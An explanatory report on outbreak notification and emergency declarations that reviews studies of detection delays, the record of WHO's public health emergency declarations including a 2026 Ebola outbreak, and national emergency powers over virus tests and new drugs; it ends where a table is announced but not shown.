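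The remaining duty was for states to build the capacity to detect and respond to outbreaks, with a first deadline of June 2012. Fewer than 20 per cent of 194 states met it, according to *Progress in Global Surveillance and Response Capacity 10 Years after Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome* (2013). The most expensive requirement was therefore largely unmet during most of the years that researchers have studied.

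The two notification deadlines, which total 72 hours, begin only when national authorities learn of an event. An outbreak in a district without a clinic can go on for weeks before then.

### Dating several hundred outbreaks

Chan, Brewer and colleagues (2010), in *Global capacity for emerging infectious disease detection*, reviewed every report in WHO's public bulletin, Disease Outbreak News, from 1996 to 2009. They found 398 outbreaks that met their criteria, which excluded seasonal diseases, single cases and deliberate releases, and estimated start dates for 281. Cholera was the most common disease, and just over half of the outbreaks were in Africa. For each outbreak, they looked for the date when someone recognised it and the date when anyone first reported it publicly.

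The median outbreak went undiscovered for 23 days and unreported in public for 32. Cox regression, which estimates how quickly events happen, gave a hazard ratio of 1.073 a year for discovery. An outbreak still undiscovered on a given day was therefore 7.3 per cent more likely to be found that day than one at the same stage a year earlier. The yearly increase for public communication was 6.2 per cent.

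If the daily chance of discovery stays constant during an outbreak, doubling that chance halves the typical wait. Over 12 years, a 7.3 per cent annual gain multiplies the chance by 1.073¹², or about 2.3, which would cut a 30-day wait to 13 days. Timothy Brewer, one of the researchers, reported nearly the same change in a comment on MDedge, a medical news site, where he said the median time to discovery fell from 30 days in 1996 to 14 in 2008. With about 20 outbreaks a year, any single year's median is unreliable, but the trend is clear.

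The gain was uneven. The Western Pacific was the only WHO region with a statistically significant improvement in discovery, and public communication improved significantly only there and in the Eastern Mediterranean.

Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues (2016), in *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014*, added five more years and 66 more outbreaks.

| | 1996–2009 | 1996–2014 |
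|---|---|---|
| Outbreaks with a known start date | 281 | 347 |
| Median days to discovery | 23 | 20 |
| Median days to public communication | 32 | 32 |
| Annual gain in the rate of discovery | 7.3% | 5.5% |
| Annual gain in the rate of public communication | 6.2% | 2.5% |

Adding five years to the series cut the annual improvement in how quickly outbreaks were made public by more than half, so reporting in those years was probably no faster than before and may have been slower. The two datasets differ somewhat, because the later team also searched Google and the medical literature for missing start and discovery dates. Still, progress stalled in the years when the regulations were fully in force.

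Neither study measured notifications to WHO. WHO can keep a state's notification confidential, so a government could meet the 24-hour deadline every time without changing the date of the first public report. The published series can show whether the public learned of outbreaks sooner, but not whether WHO did.

### Gains before 2007

Kluberg and colleagues compared outbreaks before and after 15 June 2007, when the regulations took effect, and found a hazard ratio of 1.84 for discovery. A discovery rate 1.84 times as high shortens the typical wait by about 46 per cent, not by 84 per cent as they report. The hazard ratio for public communication was 1.18, which was not statistically significant.

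Even the ratio for discovery is weak evidence for the regulations, because a steady trend would produce most of it. If outbreaks fall evenly across the 19 years, the average outbreak after any cut-off date comes 9.5 years later than the average one before it. At a gain of 5.5 per cent a year, the expected ratio is 1.055⁹·⁵, about 1.66, without any special effect in 2007. That is well inside the study's margin of error of 1.44 to 2.35. Kluberg and colleagues also repeated the comparison with other cut-off years and found the largest ratio, 2.01, in 2005.

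A cut-off in June 2005 comes only three weeks after the Assembly adopted the regulations, too soon for new laboratories or trained staff, and other evidence points to an earlier change. This weakens the possible defence that states began preparing at adoption, before the regulations bound them, as manufacturers can when they expect a ban.

*Timeliness of Nongovernmental versus Governmental Global Outbreak Communications* (Mondor, Brownstein and colleagues, 2012) compares outbreaks before and after 12 March 2003, when the world learned of SARS. The median delay fell from 39.5 days to 29 for outbreaks that governments made public first, and from 29 days to 21.5 for those that unofficial sources reported first. The regulations were in force for two and a half years of the later period, so they could have contributed, but a response to SARS would explain the shorter delays at least as well.

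Tsai and colleagues compared the dates on which WHO and ProMED-mail, an independent outbreak reporting service, published 322 reports of avian flu and H1N1 flu between 2003 and 2009. ProMED-mail published about four days earlier on average, and its lead narrowed over time. They attribute the narrowing to the adoption of the regulations, but the sharp drop in the lead came in 2003 and 2004, before the Assembly had adopted them. They also caution that a narrower lead does not mean that either service learned of outbreaks sooner after they began.

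The best evidence that the regulations made outbreaks known sooner comes from the longest delays. Kluberg and colleagues found an average of 2.5 outbreaks a year that took more than 102 days to discover before the regulations, and none afterwards. Public communication delays of more than 117 days fell from 2.4 a year to 0.75. The data include somewhat fewer outbreaks from the later years, but the drop is too small to explain the fall to zero.

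The regulations could also have worked without improving the averages. Disease Outbreak News contains only outbreaks that WHO eventually published, so it omits any that governments successfully hid. If WHO's new right to publish without a state's confirmation brought out outbreaks that would once have stayed hidden, these would tend to be published late and so raise the median delay. A working paper by Ge (2022) reports that states which had been reluctant to disclose outbreaks did so more often after the reform, though not necessarily faster.

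The regulations set a deadline for reporting outbreaks, but states still have an incentive to hide them because other countries may respond with trade and travel bans. Worsnop (2019), in *Concealing Disease*, studied outbreak reports from 1996 to 2014 and found that better surveillance was associated with faster reporting. States especially exposed to such bans took longer to report than others with equally good surveillance. She found no overall improvement in how quickly states reported after the new regulations.

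### The internet and laboratory tests

McAlarnen and colleagues used 318 of the outbreaks that Chan's team had collected to find which features of a country were associated with a shorter delay between the first record of an outbreak and the first public report. Internet use and press freedom had the strongest associations. The expected delay was more than a month in a country with no internet users and one day in a country where 75 in 100 people were online. In China, the expected delay fell from 13.3 days in 2003 to 5.7 days in 2009.

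Those estimates come from a model that had no term for the regulations or for the passage of time. Internet use rose almost everywhere between 1996 and 2009, so its estimated effect could include the effects of anything else that improved over the same years, such as surveillance that governments built because of SARS or the new rules. The result is evidence that the internet was a major cause, but it does not establish how much of the improvement was due to the internet.

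The case is stronger because online reports were already revealing outbreaks before any legal change. The Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN), a Canadian system that searches online news for signs of disease, was the first to pick up 56 per cent of the 578 outbreaks that WHO verified between July 1998 and August 2001, according to *Use of Unstructured Event-Based Reports for Global Infectious Disease Surveillance*. WHO was therefore using unofficial reports at least six years before the regulations expressly allowed it to. GPHIN also detected an unusual respiratory illness in Guangdong on 27 November 2002, 76 days before China's report to WHO, but nobody could oblige the Chinese government to answer questions about it. The 2005 rules were meant to close this gap between a rumour and an official answer, and that is where one would expect them to help most.

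Better diagnostic tests probably explain less of the trend. In Kluberg's data, the median time to laboratory confirmation was 36 days, longer than the median time to discovery or the first public report. Confirmation also sped up by only 3.6 per cent a year, less than discovery did. Faster tests cannot have sped up discoveries made without them. But some outbreaks are discovered only through a test, and no study has isolated the effect of better tests.

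*Did Advances in Global Surveillance and Notification Systems Make a Difference in the 2009 H1N1 Pandemic?* reconstructs the sequence of events in the flu pandemic and estimates that more urgent testing of samples from California could have brought the global alert forward by about a week, to 18 April. By then the virus had spread through Mexico and the United States. The study concludes that recognizing the pandemic could have taken much longer without that spring's international communication, but that nobody can quantify the difference.

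### Where the remaining delay lies

Researchers have also asked the people who report outbreaks what delays them. Talwar, Katz and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the barriers and enablers to outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region*, planned a survey of field epidemiologists, with a target of 335 responses, followed by interviews. *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* (Talwar, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) gives the results, based on 56 usable survey responses from 19 countries and territories, and 16 interviews. Half of the respondents said that a lack of staff had a high impact on reporting, and 71 per cent said the same of training in what to report and how. Interviewees also described fears for the economy and for reputations. The sample is small and self-selected, and the study did not measure delays in days, so it cannot show whether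 reporting has become faster. It does suggest that much of the difficulty arises well below the national government, which is responsible for notifying WHO.

In 2021 Tom Frieden, a former head of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and colleagues proposed the 7-1-7 target. Countries should detect a suspected outbreak within seven days of its emergence, notify the public health authorities within one day of detection, and complete seven early response actions within seven days of notification. WHO has since put the target in its general programme of work, according to *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response*, a study of Thailand. The one-day target is for notifying the responsible authority at home and is separate from the duty to tell WHO.

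Researchers and health officials in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda applied the target to 41 events from 2018 to 2022.

| Stage | Events that met the target | Median time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection within 7 days | 22 (54%) | 6 days | 157 days |
| Notification within 1 day | 29 (71%) | 0 days | 24 days |
| Early response within 7 days | 20 (49%) | 8 days | 72 days |
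| All three | 11 (27%) | | |

The officials helped choose and review their own countries' events, so the scores may be too favorable. Even so, notification was the quickest stage, with a median of less than a day, while detection and response each took about a week. A stricter notification deadline could save little time in a typical event, although it might matter in the few that stalled for weeks.

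In WHO's African region, the time to detect an outbreak fell from 14 days in 2017 to 7 in 2018 and 4 in 2019, according to Prevent Epidemics, a website that promotes timeliness targets. Three years is a short series, and the fall came a decade after the regulations took effect and soon after the West African Ebola epidemic. It may be a late effect of the duty to build capacity, or the epidemic may have brought in money and staff. In the five-country review, 25 of the 41 obstacles to detection were in clinics and hospitals. The regulations could speed up detection there only through the duty to build capacity. Most states had not met that duty by the first deadline, and they face no penalty for missing it.

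## Has declaring an international health emergency sped up the response?

Once WHO knows about an outbreak, its Director-General can declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). Directors-General have done so nine times since 2009. The time from the first report to the declaration has ranged from a week to almost a year. In May 2026 it was only 12 days, but the outbreak still became the second-largest Ebola epidemic on record. Early declarations seem to speed up some funding and research, but there is little evidence that they speed up the measures that stop a disease from spreading.

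### What a declaration does

Under the International Health Regulations, a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) is an extraordinary event that puts other states at risk through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. The regulations set no threshold for cases or deaths, and the disease need not have crossed a border.

The Director-General consults the affected state and normally convenes an Emergency Committee of outside experts. Its members advise on whether the event meets the criteria and on what WHO should recommend. Opinio Juris' *The Declaration of a Public Health Emergency of International Concern* (2020) explains that members may weigh only the legal criteria. The decision belongs to the Director-General. In July 2022 Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, who has held the post since 2017, declared an emergency over mpox,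 a viral disease related to smallpox, against his committee's advice. No Director-General had overruled a committee before, according to a 2025 study of 101 committee statements, *How have PHEIC determinations changed since the COVID-19 pandemic?*

After a declaration, the Director-General issues temporary recommendations, such as screening travellers who leave an affected area or keeping borders open. The recommendations are not binding, and governments face no penalty for ignoring them. A declaration can therefore speed up a response only if it persuades governments and donors to act, or if other organisations have tied their own plans to it.

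Until 2025 the regulations had only one level of alarm. Tedros suggested an intermediate level after the COVID-19 declaration, and Durrheim, Gostin and Moodley (2020), in *When does a major outbreak become a Public Health Emergency*, proposed three levels, the lowest for a high-risk outbreak in a single country. Governments instead added a level at the top. Under amendments that the World Health Assembly adopted in June 2024, in force since September 2025, the Director-General can declare a "pandemic emergency". This is a PHEIC caused by a communicable disease that meets four further conditions:

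- it has spread widely to and within several states, or is at high risk of doing so
- it exceeds the capacity of their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so
- it causes substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so
- it requires rapid, equitable and enhanced international action.

The Director-General can declare the new level on high risk alone, so the declaration does not have to come late. But the recommendations are still only advice, and the change does not add the earlier signal that critics wanted for worrying outbreaks that fall short of a PHEIC. By November 2026 Tedros had not used the new level.

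### Nine declarations

The table shows the number of days since the first report to WHO, or the nearest equivalent. Most of the dates up to 2020 come from *An analysis of International Health Regulations Emergency Committees* (Mullen, Potter and colleagues, 2020).

| Event | First report | First committee meeting | Declaration | Days from report to meeting | Days from report to declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
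| Influenza | 18 April 2009 | 25 April 2009 | 25 April 2009 | 7 | 7 |
| Polio | No single date | 28 April 2014 | 5 May 2014 | – | – |
| Ebola, West Africa | 23 March 2014 | 6 August 2014 | 8 August 2014 | 136 | 138 |
| Zika | 1 December 2015 | 1 February 2016 | 1 February 2016 | 62 | 62 |
| Ebola, Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) | 1 August 2018 | 17 October 2018 | 17 July 2019 | 77 | 350 |
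| COVID-19 | 31 December 2019 | 22 January 2020 | 30 January 2020 | 22 | 30 |
| Mpox | 7 May 2022 | 23 June 2022 | 23 July 2022 | 47 | 77 |
| Mpox | No single date | 14 August 2024 | 14 August 2024 | – | – |
| Ebola, DRC and Uganda | 5 May 2026 | 19 May 2026 | 17 May 2026 | 14 | 12 |

The starting dates are not strictly comparable. Polio in 2014 and mpox in 2024 were known diseases whose spread had worsened over months. The count for Zika starts with an alert about neurological disorders, because those disorders, rather than the virus alone, led the committee to recommend an emergency. The count for Ebola in 2026 starts with a report of an unidentified illness, and laboratories confirmed the virus ten days later, two days before the declaration.

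In six of the dated cases the committee met on or before the day of the declaration, and in five of them most of the wait came before the first meeting. The procedure can be quick. In 2009 the committee met by teleconference within 48 hours of the decision to convene it, according to the *World Health Organization Perspective on Implementation of International Health Regulations*. The long waits happened because the Director-General had not yet called a meeting, or because the committee met and advised against a declaration. A faster procedure could have saved only a few days.

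The table also leaves out events that never led to a declaration. WHO first heard of Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), caused by a new coronavirus, in September 2012. The committee first met 290 days later and held ten meetings over two years without recommending a declaration, even after an outbreak of 186 cases in South Korea. Committees also advised against declaring emergencies for yellow fever in 2016 and for an earlier Congolese Ebola outbreak in 2018.

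### Why committees held back

Mullen and colleagues compared 66 committee statements on nine events with the three criteria and found that committees applied them inconsistently. The Zika committee recommended declaring an emergency without mentioning international spread or the need for a coordinated response. The yellow fever committee recommended against declaring one, although it saw a risk of international spread and wanted more international support. Committees called influenza and Zika extraordinary partly because little was known about the viruses, but they never called MERS or COVID-19 extraordinary, though both were caused by new viruses.

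The study of 101 statements from 2009 to 2023 found the same inconsistency, but also found that committees explained more over time. Statements averaged 1,020 words before COVID-19 and 2,992 afterwards, and the mpox committee of 2022 was the first to discuss all three criteria in detail. The two studies even differ on the first influenza statement, of 217 words. Mullen and colleagues record that the committee considered the event extraordinary, while the later study finds no explicit mention of this. Both studies rely on published statements, so they can't show whether members reasoned badly or only explained their reasoning badly.

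The slowest declaration was for the Ebola outbreak of 2018 to 2020 in the eastern DRC. The committee first met in October 2018, when there were 216 confirmed cases, and declined to recommend declaring an emergency. It declined again in April 2019. By its June meeting the disease had reached Uganda. Members accepted that this was international spread but still advised against a declaration.

Preben Aavitsland, the acting chair, told reporters in June that the committee saw nothing to gain from declaring an emergency and potentially a lot to lose. Members thought formal recommendations would not improve the response. They feared that other countries would react by closing borders and restricting trade, which would hurt the Congolese economy and the people fighting the outbreak. This reverses the insurance argument for emergency powers, since a power that doesn't speed up the response isn't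 worth using if it does real harm.

Critics replied that the regulations do not let the committee weigh such consequences. On that view, the outbreak had met the criteria months earlier. Durrheim and colleagues think it qualified by the second meeting, because the regulations require only a risk of spread. The committee soon abandoned its own position. In July, after a case in Goma, a city of two million people on the Rwandan border, it advised a declaration partly so that the world would "take notice", although drawing attention is not one of the criteria either.

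The committee's view of the benefits is harder to judge. Durrheim and colleagues write that the declaration coincided with more resources and international attention, leading to a major reduction in cases. The evidence on money is fairly good, because a week after the declaration the World Bank announced up to $300 million. The evidence on cases is weaker, because weekly cases had peaked in the spring and were already declining before the declaration. The United Nations had also appointed a coordinator in May to strengthen the response. There were 2,501 cases by the declaration, about 72 per cent of the final total of 3,481 reported in Axadle's *DRC’s Ebola crisis deepens as WHO maintains its response*, so an earlier declaration could have reached far more of the epidemic.

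### A quick declaration in 2026

On 17 May 2026 Tedros declared an emergency over Ebola before convening a committee, which no Director-General had done before. The formal determination, WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), is dated 17 May, and on 25 May Tedros said he had made the decision early on Sunday 17 May, according to WHO (2026). A WHO (2026) outbreak notice instead gives 16 May, and allAfrica's *DRC-Uganda Ebola Emergency Followed IHR Procedures* quotes Tedros as saying 18 May.

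The first known suspected patient, a health worker, fell ill on 24 April in Ituri, a province in the north-east of the DRC. On 5 May WHO received an alert about an unknown illness in Mongbwalu, a mining area where four health workers had died within four days. Investigators went there on 13 May, and two days later a laboratory in Kinshasa identified the Bundibugyo virus, a rare relative of the virus that has caused most Ebola epidemics. Uganda confirmed two imported cases on 15 and 16 May. By the time Tedros acted, the DRC had reported 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths.

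He relied on Article 12 of the regulations, under which the Director-General consults the affected states on the determination and then seeks the committee's views. *Use of Revised International Health Regulations during Influenza A (H1N1) Epidemic, 2009* describes the same sequence, so the power was not new. Directors-General could have done the same since 2007, but for 19 years they all chose to hear from the committee first.

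The committee met on 19 May and agreed with the declaration, so declaring the emergency before the meeting saved two days. The saving was only partial because, although WHO published advice alongside the declaration, the temporary recommendations had to wait for the committee and came out on 22 May, according to WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026).

Two days can matter little compared with late detection. Suppose cases double every 14 days (an invented figure) and starting the response earlier delays the whole epidemic curve by the same number of days. Starting two days earlier would then reduce the number of cases at any later date by 1 − 2^(−2/14), or about 9 per cent. Detecting the outbreak two weeks sooner would halve it.

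### What the early declaration changed

The best-documented effect on funding is small. WHO (2026) reports that by 20 May Tedros had approved $3.9 million from its Contingency Fund for Emergencies, including $3.4 million announced that day. The fund can pay out without a PHEIC, so the declaration was not legally required, though it may have helped WHO raise more money from others. South Africa announced a contribution to the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention eight days after the declaration.

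*Day Zero* (2026), from the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat, treated the declaration as the start of the 100 Days Mission, an international effort to have vaccines, tests and treatments ready within 100 days of such an alarm. This gave researchers a common starting date, but they had no finished vaccine for Bundibugyo. Research moved quickly at first, and WHO's advisers on candidate vaccines met on 19 May, according to WHO (2026). The hundred days ended on 25 August, but a trial did not begin until October, using a vaccine licensed against a different Ebola virus, according to Libnanews' *Ebola in DRC*. By 17 November, six months after the declaration, two vaccines designed for Bundibugyo had still not entered the trial.

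Far more staff and equipment arrived over the following months. allAfrica's *Six Months On, Accessing Hard-to-Reach Communities Key to Halting Ebola Outbreak* (2026) reports that the number of laboratories able to test for the virus grew from two to more than two dozen. Responders had set up close to 2,000 treatment beds and trained more than 17,000 community health workers. Much of this would have happened without the declaration because of the size of the epidemic. In November Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity, said that supplies and staff were not reaching several hotspots outside Ituri. Late pay for health workers also slowed the response.

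The declaration may also have caused the harm that the 2019 committee feared. WHO advised governments not to suspend flights or refuse entry to travellers. On 17 November Tedros said that some countries still had blanket travel restrictions, and that these hindered the response and discouraged countries from reporting outbreaks quickly. Governments might have imposed them without a declaration, since news of Ebola alone can lead them to close borders, but the declaration evidently did not prevent the restrictions.

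### Conflict, late detection and the missing vaccine

At the opening of the committee's third meeting on 17 November, Tedros reported more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths in the DRC, across 67 health zones in eight provinces, according to dpa-AFX's *Ebola Cases More Than Double In 3 Months In DR Congo* (2026). At a press briefing that day, he updated the totals to more than 11,300 cases and 5,500 deaths. Between 400 and 500 new cases were appearing each week. Kenya had reported nine cases linked to one imported case, and Nigeria had one imported case. The committee advised keeping the emergency in place. On 27 November, WHO (2026) published updated recommendations calling for better security and faster research.

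Three weeks passed between the first known patient's symptoms on 24 April and laboratory confirmation on 15 May. (WHO calls this a four-week gap, but the dates it gives are three weeks apart.) Health workers were slow to suspect Ebola because its early symptoms resemble those of malaria and influenza. They were then misled by the standard rapid test, which cannot detect Bundibugyo, and all 20 samples from one health zone came back negative. By the time WHO could declare an emergency, there were several chains of infection and patients were dying at home.

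Conflict made it harder for responders to catch up. Fighting in Ituri had displaced more than 100,000 people in the weeks before the declaration, and insecurity kept response teams from tracing contacts and moving samples. After an attack on the town of Cantine-Aloya killed 66 civilians, including three caregivers, health teams lost track of more than 1,000 contacts. In November, two-thirds of confirmed deaths were still occurring outside treatment centres, which suggests that teams were finding many patients too late to isolate them.

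The lack of a vaccine mattered, but earlier outbreaks show that it cannot be the whole explanation. In 2012 the DRC ended a Bundibugyo outbreak in 101 days, after 59 cases, with no vaccine and no international emergency declaration. The 2018–2020 outbreak, in some of the same conflict-affected areas as the current one, had 3,481 recorded cases even though responders had an effective vaccine against the virus that caused it.

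Uganda is the closest comparison to the DRC, since it faced the same virus under the same declaration, also without a vaccine. WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) records that Uganda had detected no new cases since 16 July, while the committee called the outbreak's growth in the DRC a matter of grave concern. Uganda confirmed its first case four days after the patient entered hospital, traced contacts and postponed a religious festival that can draw two million people. Its task was also easier, because it began with a couple of imported cases in its capital rather than an established epidemic in a war zone. The declaration covered both countries, so it can't explain the difference between them, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from Uganda's quick work and how much from its better starting position.

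By November the Congolese response had halted rapid transmission in most of the early centres of the outbreak, including Mongbwalu, despite the conflict. New areas then became infected faster than teams could control them.

### The weeks after the alarm in 2020

The COVID-19 committee's first meeting, on 22 January 2020, ended in a tied vote, the first known. It met again the next day and still could not agree. On 30 January it advised declaring an emergency, and Tedros did so the same day. In that week confirmed cases in mainland China rose from 571 to 7,736, so critics have treated the delay as a serious failure. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the pandemic for WHO, concluded in 2021 that WHO could have declared the emergency by 22 January.

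An extra eight days of warning would have helped only governments that acted on it. Jee (2020), a member of the committee, writes in *WHO International Health Regulations Emergency Committee for the COVID-19 outbreak* that one purpose of the declaration was to alert countries with weak health systems so that they would prepare promptly. WHO published a response plan on 3 February. Some governments restricted travel from China, against the committee's advice, but many did little at home for the next five weeks. The Independent Panel called February 2020 a lost month.

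On 11 March, 41 days after the declaration, Tedros described the outbreak as a pandemic. The word had no legal meaning under the regulations at the time, yet governments appeared to respond to it. In *Coronavirus*, a comment for the think tank Chatham House, Clift (2020) counts at least 16 countries that announced lockdowns in the following week. The American president mentioned WHO's announcement when he declared a national emergency on 13 March.

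Clift finds it hard to believe that WHO's announcement of a pandemic had no effect, but concedes that evidence of rapid spread was by then all around. Italy had locked down the whole country on 9 March, and its crowded hospitals showed other governments what they could expect. If governments were reacting to Italy's crisis, calling the outbreak a pandemic in February would have had little effect. If they were reacting to the announcement, a month of possible warning was lost because WHO feared that the word "pandemic" would lead governments to give up on containment. The dates alone can't show which was the cause, since everything happened within days. Either way, WHO had declared an international health emergency six weeks earlier without prompting comparable action from the same governments.

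### Did preparedness scores predict outcomes?

Many of the countries that waited had been rated well prepared. The Global Health Security Index of 2019, which scored 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, ranked the United States first and the United Kingdom second. Both later had some of the highest COVID-19 death tolls among rich countries. Najmul Haider and colleagues (2020) found that neither the index nor WHO's country evaluations correlated with how quickly countries detected the disease or how many people died of it.

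Raw death counts are a poor test because they make countries that undercount deaths or have young populations look better prepared than they are. Suppose a well-prepared country has 200 deaths per 100,000 people and records all of them, while a poorly prepared one has 150 and records 30. The recorded figures make the second country look almost seven times safer. But if the first has an elderly population with 300 expected deaths per 100,000, and the second a young population with 100, then the first had two-thirds of its expected deaths and the second had one and a half times as many as expected.

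Jorge Ledesma and colleagues (2023) made both corrections, using estimates of excess deaths, and found that countries with higher index scores had lower mortality. The United States was an outlier. Some of the team had helped create the index, so they had some interest in the result, but the corrections are reasonable.

A study of 177 countries in The Lancet (COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators, 2022) also allowed for age and under-reporting, but found that preparedness scores did not predict infection rates or the risk of death once infected. Countries where people trusted their government and each other had fewer infections. The question remains unsettled, but the Lancet study may have reached a different result because it also allowed for national income. Rich countries tend to score higher, so much of what the index predicts may be the effect of wealth. Both studies measured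 infections or deaths over many months, so they do not show whether better-prepared countries acted sooner.

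## When have national emergency powers saved time?

An emergency power in domestic law can change what a company or laboratory may do on the day an official uses it, whereas a WHO declaration leaves the action to governments. In the United States, such a power has put new drugs under control months or years earlier than the ordinary procedure would have. Similar powers over virus tests helped South Korea in early 2020 but held back American laboratories. The European ban on British beef in 1996 took a week, but came after more than nine years of warnings.

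### Virus tests in South Korea

South Korea created its emergency power after the 2015 MERS outbreak, when hospitals had no approved test kits and had to use products sold only for research. The government added two clauses to the rules under the Medical Device Act, as Kim (2022) explains in *Biodefense and emergency use authorization*. During a public health emergency, as defined in the infectious disease law, the head of the disease agency can ask the drug ministry to exempt a kit from the usual approval.

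South Korea confirmed its first case of COVID-19 on 20 January 2020. A week later, three days before WHO declared an international emergency, officials called medical companies to a meeting at Seoul's train station. The Star's *How Korea trounced U.S. in race to test people for coronavirus* (2020) reports that more than 20 companies attended. According to The Japan Times (2020), officials told them that emergency authorisation was coming and that they should hurry.

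The disease agency invited applications the next day, and on 29 January it published its own testing method for manufacturers to use as a reference. The agency received the first request that day, and the drug ministry approved it on 4 February, according to MFDS's *EUA(Emergency Use Authorization) Process for COVID-19 in Korea* (2020). By 7 February, 11 days after the meeting, 47 medical institutions had passed proficiency tests and started testing. National capacity rose from 2,000 to about 20,000 tests a day. Officials needed this capacity on 20 February, when they began testing about 9,000 members of a church in Daegu.

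South Korea's expansion of diagnostic laboratories for COVID-19 in 2020 took 10 days from the call for applications, compared with about 60 days for Zika in 2016, according to Park, Kim and Lee (2025), in *Optimal Timing for Expanding Diagnostic Laboratories, South Korea*. The same power existed in both years, so the law alone can't explain the difference. By 2020 officials had used the procedure once, and the new test worked on the same principle as the Zika test. Zika was also a smaller threat to South Korea, so officials had less reason to rush in 2016.

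Counting from the first case gives a different result. In 2015, without the power, commercial laboratories joined the testing 15 days after the first reported MERS case and hospitals after 18 days. Hospitals also joined after 18 days in 2020, so the power didn't bring them in any sooner. The comparison is a little unfair, because scientists had known the MERS virus since 2012 and the COVID-19 virus for only weeks. The clearer gain was that in 2020 hospitals had government-checked kits before the large cluster appeared, rather than in the middle of it.

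### Virus tests in the United States

Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its emergency power in 2004, after the anthrax letters of 2001. Under section 564 of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the health secretary must first determine that an emergency exists or could arise, and declare that it justifies emergency use of a type of product. FDA may then authorise an unapproved product if there is reason to believe the product may work, if its likely benefits outweigh its risks and if no adequate approved alternative exists.

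The secretary made that declaration for COVID-19 tests on 4 February 2020, and FDA authorised a test from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) the same day. FDA had received the complete application only a day earlier, according to *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies To Address the Need* (2022), a review by the health department's inspector general. CDC sent test kits to 115 laboratories, but contamination during manufacturing had spoiled many of the kits. By 10 February ten public health laboratories had reported problems, and on 21 February FDA learned that only seven laboratories were using the test.

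Hospital and university laboratories could normally have filled the gap, because they often design tests for use on their own premises and FDA had generally not required approval for these. The health secretary's declaration of a public health emergency on 31 January was intended to loosen the rules, but it tightened them for these laboratories. After the declaration, FDA announced that any COVID-19 test on the market would need emergency authorisation, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *COVID-19 Tests Highlight Need for Strengthened FDA Oversight and Diagnostics Legislation* (2021).

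FDA's legal authority over laboratory services was doubtful. Evans and Clayton (2020), in *Deadly Delay*, argue that many laboratories treated FDA's guidance as binding although the agency lacked clear power over them. According to FDA Law Blog's *FDA, Testing, and COVID-19* (2020), they also argue that Section 564, which covers medical products, gives FDA no new power over laboratory services. FDA later tried to settle the question with a general rule, which a federal court struck down in 2025.

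On 24 February the public health laboratories' association asked FDA to let some members use their own tests. Five days later FDA announced that qualified laboratories could start testing once they had validated a test and notified the agency, and could apply for authorisation afterwards. Seven laboratories had notified FDA within a week, 65 by late March and 245 by 11 May.

| | South Korea | United States |
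|---|---|---|
| First confirmed case | 20 January 2020 | 20 January 2020 |
| First test authorised | 4 February | 4 February |
| Second test authorised | 12 February | 29 February |
| People tested by 25 February | Over 35,000 | 425 |
| Tests authorised by late March | 5 | 23 |

Choi's *Emergency Approval Granted for Additional COVID-19 Diagnostic Kits* gives the date of the second Korean authorisation. Kim takes the figures for people tested from a congressional hearing. Relative to population, South Korea had tested roughly 500 times as many people as the United States. The last row shows that the number of authorisations is a poor measure of speed, since the United States had far more by late March but got them too late.

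The authorisation rule delayed American laboratories by at most 25 days, from 4 to 29 February, and probably by less. GAO's *COVID-19* (2022), a report by Congress's audit office, records FDA's reply that until the end of February no developer except CDC had submitted data from patient samples. Of the 226 developers in the inspector general's survey that had tried to obtain validation material, 173 found it challenging or somewhat challenging. But many laboratories did not know that they could apply, and FDA itself had set the standard that made samples so necessary. On 29 February it relaxed the authorisation rule and also began accepting fewer patient samples and more artificial ones, so it is unclear from the laboratories' later progress which requirement had been holding them back.

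Kim attributes the different results to the original purposes of the two laws. South Korea designed its power for diagnostic kits, while Congress was thinking of mass treatment after an attack. This explanation is consistent with the vaccine authorisations, which came promptly in the United States and more slowly in South Korea. But the American law also covered tests, and the FDA authorised its first test on the same day as South Korea did.

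The most important design choice was how each government found its test developers. South Korea was just as strict about authorisation, since private hospitals could use only approved or authorised kits. But its officials recruited many companies, gave them a working method and, with a professional society of laboratory doctors, compared the kits with the government's own test. FDA worked with developers that came forward, but it expected CDC's test to meet early demand, and most other developers had to find their own samples. If every new test had an independent 20 per cent chance of failing (an invented figure), a country relying on one test would have a 20 per cent chance of having no working test, while a country with three would have less than a 1 per cent chance. South Korea also had only one authorised kit until 12 February, but it was already evaluating others. When CDC's kits failed,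 the American rule on laboratories' own tests removed the usual fallback.

On 16 March 2020, FDA let companies sell antibody tests, which detect past infection, without any authorisation. FDA officials later called this policy "flawed", and the agency eventually removed more than 260 commercial antibody tests from its list. GAO asked FDA to decide in advance when it would allow unauthorised tests in an emergency. FDA issued draft guidance in May 2024 but had not completed it by February 2025.

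### Temporary control of new drugs in the United States

New drugs of abuse allow a closer comparison, because the same substance often goes through an emergency procedure and then the ordinary one. Under the ordinary procedure, the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) must obtain a scientific evaluation from the health department before controlling a drug. The evaluation covers eight factors, including the drug's pharmacology and risk of dependence. The U.S. Code (2011) requires the evaluation only "within a reasonable time" and bars DEA from controlling the drug if the department recommends against it.

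In 1984 Congress added a faster route, which lets DEA place a drug in Schedule I, the strictest category, when necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to public safety. DEA considers only three factors: the history and pattern of abuse, the extent of abuse, and the risk to public health. It must publish its intention at least 30 days beforehand. The order lasts up to two years and can be extended by one year if the ordinary procedure is under way, according to GAO's *Synthetic Opioids* (2021). Before 2012 the order lasted up to one year, with a possible six-month extension.

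The table counts the days from DEA's notice of intent in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

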